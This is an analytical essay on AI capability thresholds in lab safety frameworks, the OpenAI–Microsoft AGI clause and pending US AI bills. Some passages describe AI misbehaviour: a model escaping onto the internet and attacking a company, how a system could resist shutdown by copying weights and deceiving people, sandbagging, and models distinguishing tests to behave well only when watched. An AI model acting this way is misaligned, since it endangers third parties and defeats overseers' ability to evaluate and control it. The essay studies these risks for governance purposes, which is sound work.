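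It makes sense to set thresholds for specific capabilities because safeguards are specific too. A filter that blocks questions about making viruses won't stop a model from sabotaging its successor's code. A company that knew only that its model was an AGI wouldn't know which of these problems to prepare for.

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which capabilities to track. According to The Decoder, the danger a capability poses must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, arguing that it didn't fit the criteria. Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Requiring a danger to be measurable is practical, but it can exclude dangers that nobody has a good test for yet. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list of "research" categories. Axios' *OpenAI updates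 its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that these include concealing capabilities, evading safeguards and preventing shutdown.

### From a path to harm to a safeguard

Turning a worry into a usable threshold takes six steps:

1. Describe a path to harm, including who would do what and what currently stops them.
2. Name the ability that would remove the obstacle.
3. Choose an indicator, something that testers can observe without causing the harm.
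4. Test with strong elicitation, which means working hard to get the model's best performance.
5. Add a margin, so that the warning comes before the danger.
6. Attach a safeguard that blocks the path.

A biological attack might begin with a few people who have science degrees and want to release a known disease. They lack an expert's practical knowledge and can't easily ask an expert for help. The dangerous capability is therefore giving non-experts expert-level help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets its threshold at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

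Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon. A system meets it if a well-funded team could use the system in place of one of the few hundred specialists such a project would otherwise need, and the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model that could only explain known methods might meet the lower threshold but fall far short of this one.

Testers need a measurable indicator because "significantly" doesn't specify an amount. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they can set a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Suppose 5 of 50 biology graduates succeed with only a search engine, and 20 of another 50 succeed with a search engine and the model. The model has raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, but someone still has to judge whether that increase is significant.

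The result also depends on which tools the first group may use. If they had last year's model, each new model might add only a little help, and none would cross the threshold even if the models together helped a lot. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Genewein and colleagues limited their human teams to the technology of 2010 for the same reason.

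Strong elicitation means testing the model as a determined attacker would use it, with its refusals bypassed or removed, good tools and many attempts. If a model gives a correct plan 10% of the time, the chance of at least one correct plan in ten independent attempts is 65% (1 − 0.9^10), though the attacker would still have to recognise it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, including choosing the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's capabilities was low.

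The safeguards should match the path. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. It also grants exemptions to trusted users, rewards people who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model against theft. Anthropic tests these safeguards too. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons classifiers. The company's goal was for the system to find at least as many weaknesses as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, and it considers that goal met.

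OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each danger, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical.

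People can disagree about whether a real event meets even a carefully worded threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. In July 2026, one of its models exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Both readings are reasonable, because one successful attack is little evidence of whether a model can exploit flaws of "every severity" or in "many systems". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but announced that it could not rule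 out Critical capabilities in a newer model.

### Three thresholds for automated AI research

The path to harm is less direct for automated AI research. Anthropic's concern is that AI could speed up its own improvement so much that all the other dangerous capabilities would follow very quickly. It considers its threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
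- AI capabilities are improving at double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Anthropic may either observe this or expect it. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally uses three times as much compute each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

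The three companies' thresholds compare as follows:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | High: meaningful help for people with basic relevant training to create known threats | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
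| AI research, earlier level | None | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| AI research, later level | Replacing the research staff, or doubling the rate of progress | Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

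The biological thresholds are fairly similar, since all of them concern help for people who couldn't create a biological threat alone. The research thresholds differ much more. A company that used AI to progress three times as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold figure. Google DeepMind's earlier level gives no advance warning because people must already have used the model to speed up research, whereas Anthropic's threshold can give some because an expected speedup is enough.

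### How large the margin should be

A model can become dangerous between two rounds of tests. Google DeepMind's framework therefore uses alert thresholds, which should warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round. How far below the danger they need to be depends on the speed of progress:

warning level = danger level / (e × 2^((i + s)/d))

where:

- i is the time between tests.
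- s is the time needed to install safeguards after a warning.
- d is the time in which the capability doubles.
- e is the factor by which a test might underestimate the capability.

If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest trend, it grows 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2 times in six months. With tests every six months, the warning level must be below a third of the danger level, even if the tests are perfect and the safeguards are ready. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a working month:

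| Time between tests | Time to install safeguards | Possible underestimate | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None | 90 hours |
| 6 months | None | None | 50 hours |
| 6 months | 2 months | None | 34 hours |
| 6 months | 2 months | Twofold | 17 hours |

GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours, would already be above the last two warning levels. A cautious margin can therefore require action well before a model is dangerous. Acting that early is expensive, which is probably one reason companies avoid committing to a number. The 160-hour figure is invented, and no one has shown that any particular danger begins at a particular task length.

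Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" between a tested model and a dangerous one. The company found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer. It dropped the requirement in 2024, saying that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. The 2025 version required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold if the stronger safeguards weren't in place.

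A fixed buffer also lasts less time as progress accelerates. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. At double the rate it lasts less than five, so a company that tests every six months could use up the whole buffer between tests. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which helps with public releases. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

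### How close AI is to the research threshold

Some of the evidence comes from tests of research skill, such as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. The standard for each task was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, measured by the experimental compute needed to reach the same result. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

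Choosing experiments well is important because compute for them is scarce, and beating the best of several experts is a high standard. But eight tasks are a small sample, and none of them required the model to run a research programme for months. A high score on TasteVal would support, but not establish, a claim that AI can replace a company's researchers.

Another approach is to measure how fast a company is progressing. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified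 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
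| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The index can't show whether progress has doubled, because the confidence interval includes values above and below two. The lower figure for all developers could mean that the index underestimated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic's models are less specialised for benchmarks than other developers' models.

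METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the extra progress, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic was therefore far from replacing its research staff, and the case that it had met its threshold depended entirely on the rate of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

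Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up its rivals. That is a fair reason for secrecy, perhaps especially when the danger is faster AI progress, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

#### From faster research to faster progress

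A doubling of progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and Anthropic's example makes the arithmetic easy:

1. Normal progress is threefold from compute and threefold from algorithms each year, or ninefold in total.
2. Double the rate is 81-fold. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
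3. Assume that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' work and on compute for experiments, so that its speed is proportional to the square root of each. With the same compute, researchers then have to get four to nine times as much done.
4. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra considers this estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 41% and overall progress by about 21%. A threshold worded as "AI doubles our research" could therefore mean two very different things. Anthropic's own wording had this ambiguity, and the company clarified in April 2026 that it meant overall progress.

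#### Anthropic's decision

Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold.

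*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current models. One day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects. This is a strength of the policy, since a company that waited for proof of a doubling might need a year of data.

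Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the research threshold. If only future models will cross it, a lawyer could argue that the review requirement doesn't apply yet. A better rule would attach the requirement to the company's decision as well as to individual models.

### Where general definitions still matter

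Google DeepMind uses a general definition to decide what its safety research should cover. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues set the scope at "Exceptional AGI", the 99th-percentile level on Morris and colleagues' scale. This is sensible for a research agenda because the methods may take years to develop, and nobody knows which specific capabilities will be the most dangerous by then.

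Breadth and autonomy also determine how a system could cause harm. To keep running after its owners tried to shut it down, a system might have to copy its own weights, rent computers, earn money and deceive people. If it fails at any one of these and can't find another way, the whole attempt fails, so its weakest relevant ability matters more than its average. The same system has much less opportunity to attempt any of these steps if people use it only to answer single questions.

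Anthropic takes this into account in its threshold for misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers intended. The threshold covers systems that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and deceive people, that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model can therefore cross it without further training if a company starts letting the model manage the training of its successor.

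The research threshold resembles a definition of AGI for one profession. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace a whole research staff at up to five times the cost. This compares the models with a large group working together over a long period, as Ngo's (t,n)-AGI does. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI has the same fivefold cost limit. A company can avoid the word AGI in its framework, but once a path to harm requires many different skills, the company faces the same questions about people, time and price as anyone defining AGI.

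### Ruling a capability out

Ruling out a capability is hard because a model's failure on a test proves little. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests. That sample is very small. Even if everyone in a random sample of 16 says no, as many as one in six of the whole staff could disagree.

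METR (2026) also objected to the survey's wording and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic's report didn't establish its conclusion about the risk, but METR still agreed with that conclusion because other tests and months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate research.

The usual solution is to add safeguards once a company can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, instead of waiting for proof that a model has it, as OpenAI's announcement about Critical cyber capabilities suggests. For harms that can't be undone, adding safeguards too early seems better than adding them too late. But companies may soon be unable to rule out any dangerous capability, and the threshold would then no longer separate one model from another.

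A model might also perform badly on purpose. METR checked GPT-5 for this by having AI review its written reasoning, and also asked OpenAI how it had trained and tested the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. This is useful evidence as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing.

Such tests are harder to trust with newer models. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Such a model could behave well when testers are checking its behaviour and do badly when they are checking its skills. The finding doesn't show that models do this, but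 it makes results that look safe on both kinds of test less reassuring than they used to be.

### Leaving out propensity

Propensity matters most when an AI system acts on its own, because no user is supplying the bad intention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore combines three claims: the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and its safeguards would probably prevent most remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

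Such an argument can understate the risk if it treats capability, propensity and safeguards as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model could carry out serious sabotage, a 2% chance that it is inclined to, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But a model capable of serious sabotage would probably also be good at hiding its inclinations and getting around safeguards. If a model that capable has a 10% chance of being inclined to sabotage and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, the risk is 25 times as high. Capability thresholds are therefore still useful for judging propensity, since they indicate when a company should stop trusting a model's good behaviour in tests.

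### When companies change their own thresholds

The companies can rewrite these thresholds at any time. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now commits to delaying a model that crosses the research threshold only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

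OpenAI has made a similar change. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that under its revised framework it might release even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. This is partly reasonable, since a second dangerous model may add less risk than the first. But if every company follows this policy, the least cautious one effectively sets the threshold for all of them.

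Some revisions improve a threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that its research threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed down. This fits the threshold's purpose of detecting self-reinforcing progress. The change also made the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic announced a few months later that it had met the threshold, so the change evidently didn't let the company avoid that conclusion for long.

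Publishing every change, as Anthropic does, lets outsiders judge whether a revision corrects a mistake or just avoids an inconvenient result, but it doesn't let them block the revision. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses a threshold, because the companies have so much money at stake.

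## Deciding who declares a threshold crossed

A threshold with consequences needs someone to judge whether a system has crossed it, a procedure for reaching that verdict, and a way to revise the definition when it stops working. These arrangements can matter as much as the definition's wording, because somebody usually gains or loses from the verdict. A company that has to hold back any model above a danger threshold has a reason to find its own models safe, while a company whose obligations end when it builds AGI has a reason to announce that it has built one. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI this second kind of incentive for almost seven years.

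### The AGI clause

In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computation. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through its later versions. The contract became public only as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

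OpenAI said publicly, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover an AGI system. This made clear who would decide, but the wording of OpenAI's charter was too vague for anyone to check the decision, so the board could have defended almost any date.

One reason to trust the board was that the company was legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission. But declaring that AGI had been reached would also have taken OpenAI's best technology away from Microsoft, its largest investor. The technology writer Siegler calls this a huge conflict of interest, but notes that the board had to consult Microsoft. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a contractual dispute as almost inevitable. Outsiders could also take advantage of the vague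 definition of AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that Musk claimed in court filings that GPT-4 and two related models were already a form of AGI.

#### A hundred billion dollars

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The figure came from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and OpenAI's announcements of later changes to the agreement don't mention it.

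The words "only when" make the $100 billion in profit a necessary condition for AGI, not a sufficient one, though people often retell the definition as "AGI means $100 billion in profit". The Decoder also describes the profit condition as an addition to the usual test of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. On that reading, a system that earned $100 billion by placing advertisements and could do nothing else would not have been an AGI.

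Profit is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but the condition concerned the ability to generate profit, so someone would have had to forecast earnings. Fletcher and Khan also ask whether the AI itself would have to create the value. A product can make money because of its brand, its price or a lack of competitors, which have little to do with what the system can do.

The threshold may also have risen over time. California Insider reports from the Musk trial that a Microsoft memo of January 2023 gave the company's target return as $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. The target was to rise with inflation, and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. After four of these 20% increases, it would be about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI condition depended on what investors were owed, as the reported wording suggests, the profit OpenAI's systems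 needed to qualify as AGI would have risen at the same rate.

OpenAI was making a loss at the time of the report and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the condition protected Microsoft well against an early declaration. It was close to useless as a description of general intelligence, though that may not have mattered to either company.

#### The expert panel

In October 2025 the companies changed both the judge and the consequences. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, whereas Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could previously decide. The verdict now affected different rights in different ways:

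- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface on its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

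A mistaken verdict would now do less damage, because Microsoft could no longer lose access to the models overnight, but deciding whether AGI had been reached was as hard as before. OpenAI's announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply, and Siegler doubted that a panel could define AGI when the companies couldn't.

The panel could also review a declaration only after OpenAI had made one, so it could reject a premature claim but could do nothing about a late one. Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold like this can reward postponement, ambiguity and shifting definitions. Their argument fits Microsoft, which received the payments, better than OpenAI, which made them. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $10 billion for each year without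 a verified AGI.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders were losing interest in the term "AGI". The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, planned to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" at that point. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but outsiders can't easily judge whether a company has reached a target that it defines only afterwards.

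#### Fixed dates

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April they announced an amended agreement that replaced most of the terms that depended on that definition (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

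Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. He is clearly right about the payments, but the announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods. If the 2025 terms for those rights survived, a verdict before 2030 that AGI had been reached would still affect them.

The new terms are far easier to apply because a court can check a date and add up payments without deciding what counts as general intelligence. But they abandon the original clause's idea that an ordinary commercial licence should not cover AGI. If OpenAI builds an undisputed AGI in 2027, Microsoft can keep selling it for another five years.

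### An audit of the people behind a definition

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to examine such arrangements, in the same June 2026 preprint that compared verdicts under different definitions. The audit asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can verify or overturn it, and who may revise the definition and under what duty to disclose the change. Applied to the two versions of the contract with the clearest public terms, it gives these answers:

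| Question | 2019 contract | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | The companies, in nearly the words of OpenAI's charter | The companies, which did not publish it with the new terms |
| Who gains from a verdict of AGI? | OpenAI, whose new technology leaves Microsoft's licences | OpenAI, whose payments to Microsoft end |
| Who certifies it? | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, by declaring AGI |
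| Who can verify or overturn it? | Presumably a court, if Microsoft sued | The expert panel, and presumably a court |
| Who may revise it? | The two companies, in private | The two companies, in private |

The audit allows that a definition may be good even if its author has a stake in it. Aguilera Briones compares the situation to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which people have reason to distrust even if the technical content is sound. The usual remedy is an independent check, which the panel provided. But the companies could still revise everything themselves, and within six months they had removed the main reasons for having a panel.

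It is fine for two companies to change a definition in their private contract, because they bear most of the consequences. But if a law had borrowed that definition, they could have changed the public's protection in a private negotiation, which would be a serious problem.

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that independent raters still have to test the method. The audit is a set of questions with no rule for how bad the answers must be before a definition is unfit for use, so two people could fill in the same table and disagree about whether the 2025 terms were acceptable. Still, the questions are useful, and most take only a few minutes to answer if the terms are public.

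The preprint also distinguishes definitions that settle disputes from definitions that trigger precautions, which matters for legislation. A definition used to settle a dispute has to avoid false positives, because one side loses money or rights if the verdict is wrong. Some false positives are tolerable when the definition triggers a precaution, because the purpose is to act early. OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition that could settle disputes, but a safety law mostly needs one that triggers precautions. Copying a contract's strict standard of proof into such a law would make it too slow.

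### AGI and superintelligence in American law

Under the compute thresholds already in force, developers can calculate which duties apply to them. A definition in words can stay relevant for longer as technology changes, but someone has to interpret it.

The risk from a vague term in a law depends on its legal effect. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes analysing technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A loose definition of AGI does little harm there, because the committee studies and advises. If members disagree about what AGI is, they can cover both possibilities.

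The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control.

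The bill's performance condition is much weaker than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually every domain. A system that only matched people at most tasks would normally count as an AGI, but under the bill it could be a superintelligence if it also met the other two conditions. The word "potentially" broadens the definition further, because it is very hard to show that a capable programming agent could never modify itself. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the system is compared with, how much time they get or what share of tasks counts as "most". Erring on the side of inclusion is sensible in a law meant to bring systems in for testing, but the same wording would be a poor basis for a ban or a prison sentence.

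### Who could stop a model

The three main proposals before Congress in December 2026 rely less on a definition of AGI and more on giving someone the authority to judge individual models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. They differ from one another, and from a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, mainly in how a model gets blocked:

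| | Who tests | What it takes to block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | A government decision that the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Nothing beyond withholding approval, which every advanced model needs before release | Stay in force |
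| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | A decision by the Commerce Secretary that release seems unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet government standards | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Proof to a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Some would give way |

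The details of Anthropic's draft come from The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The article also reports that the company found its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

#### Which developers and models

All of these proposals target the most advanced models. Rep. Jay Obernolte's original FRONTIER Act, sponsored in July, varied its duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Larger developers can more easily afford audits and reports, but size is a weak guide to danger, as the revenue thresholds in California and New York already show. Obernolte's version would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place,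 and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one. This would close an important gap, because a company could automate its research with a model that it never sells, and a law that applied only at release would not cover that model.

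#### The burden of proof

Uncertainty about a model's capabilities would have different effects under the MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could give an amateur expert-level help with a biological weapon. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could keep the model off the market until the developer had better evidence or safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could be released unless the government persuaded a court that catastrophe was imminent, and a 20% chance of a capability that nobody has yet misused would hardly be enough.

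Tests often can't establish or rule out a dangerous capability, so this default could determine the outcome in many cases. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The word "imminent" supports this criticism, because a stolen model might be used in an attack years later, so the danger can be severe and likely without being imminent.

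The case for involving a court is that regulators make mistakes too. If evaluators are right about the 20%, a regulator that holds back every such model will hold back four harmless ones for each dangerous one. A government might also favour one company or punish another. Aguilera Briones warns that moving control of a definition from a company to a ministry can change only who captures it. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator stop a release immediately for a limited period, but require it to defend the decision in court soon afterwards. The public would then not be exposed to the model while the case was being prepared.

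In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for, at minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of this minimum because it has no binding federal standards. Its power to block models still has some value, but without a published standard, a regulator will have to argue each case from the beginning, and developers won't know in advance what they have to meet.

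#### Limits on speed

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could require specified levels of human oversight as well. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

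Such limits would need a judge even more than a capability threshold does. Even METR's study of Anthropic couldn't establish whether progress had doubled, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the company had exceeded a legal limit of twice the earlier rate. Limits on inputs such as computation would be easier to enforce but less closely related to the danger.

Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in those 18 months, to 32 times its original length.

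One part of the draft would need no threshold. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a court would only have to determine what a model did and whom it harmed, not whether the model was advanced. Liability gives developers a strong incentive to prevent ordinary damage, such as a break-in at another company's network, but little incentive to prevent a catastrophe larger than any developer could pay for.

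### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have already given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access much like its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

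OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI made agreements with four organisations that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside a company can see what a test of the finished model can't reveal, such as how staff use an unreleased model or how much computation went into an experiment. This helps in judging the automated-research threshold, which depends heavily on internal evidence. The evaluator's right to publish also makes it harder for the company to suppress an unwelcome result.

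Redactions can still remove the information readers most need to check a conclusion, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's progress. Delay may matter just as much, since a warning about a model is much less useful once the model has been in use for three months. An agreed scope can have a similar effect if it excludes the part of the company where the problem is.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates how much oversight the companies have accepted. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can compel a bank to act, and a bank can't opt out of being examined. The AI evaluators have access and a right to publish, but the announced arrangements don't give them the power to stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected in September that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress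 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that a law should require them everywhere.

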